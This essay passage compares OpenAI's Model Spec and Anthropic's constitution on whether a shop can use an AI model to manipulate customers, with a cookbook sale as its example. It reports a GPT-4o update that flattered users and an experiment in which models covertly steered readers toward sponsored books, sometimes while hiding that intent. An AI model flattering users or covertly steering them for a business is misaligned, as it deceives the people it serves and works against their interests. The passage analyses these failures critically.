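OpenAI's late 2025 versions of the Model Spec forbid the model to pursue revenue or extra sales for OpenAI as a goal in itself. In them, OpenAI also commits to not letting its models be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation. A business can still tell the model to sell its products, within the Spec's limits. The model could therefore recommend the cookbook for the shop, but not manipulate the customer into buying it. The revenue rule would not help the customer, because the sale benefits the shop rather than OpenAI.

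Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, addresses the conflict between a business and its customers more explicitly. A business may restrict what Claude does, but may not turn it against the users it is talking to. For example, a business cannot order Claude to manipulate users against their interests through false urgency. Under the constitution, Claude should also not optimise for engagement or reliance, or influence people through techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. The constitution includes a test for manipulation: if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong.

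Under these rules, Claude should refuse to invent a shortage of cookbooks. If the shortage is real, the disclosure test matters more. "Only four copies remain" passes the test if Claude would also be willing to say "I am mentioning this because you refused three other arguments". Few sellers would want to send that explanation, which is the problem Kaptein and Eckles identified in 2010. Neither document sets a number of refusals after which the model must stop.

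Publishing rules for models does not guarantee that the models will follow them. OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec prohibited its models from flattering users, but two months later the company released a GPT-4o update that flattered them. In the sponsored-book experiment, models from both companies steered readers towards sponsored titles when instructed to, and still had some success when told to hide their intent. The sponsored books were about as good as the rest, which weakens the evidence that the models broke a rule. But the experiment shows that a business can get models to do a good deal of covert steering even when their developers have disavowed manipulation.

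A developer's rules also apply only to what its model receives. Suppose the shop uses a bandit algorithm to choose the appeal and a language model to write one accurate, friendly sentence about low stock. Nothing in that request gives the model a reason to refuse. The three refusals are recorded in a separate program, which no one has set to stop. The shop could include them in the request, and the model could then suggest leaving the customer alone, but only the shop can decide to send nothing.
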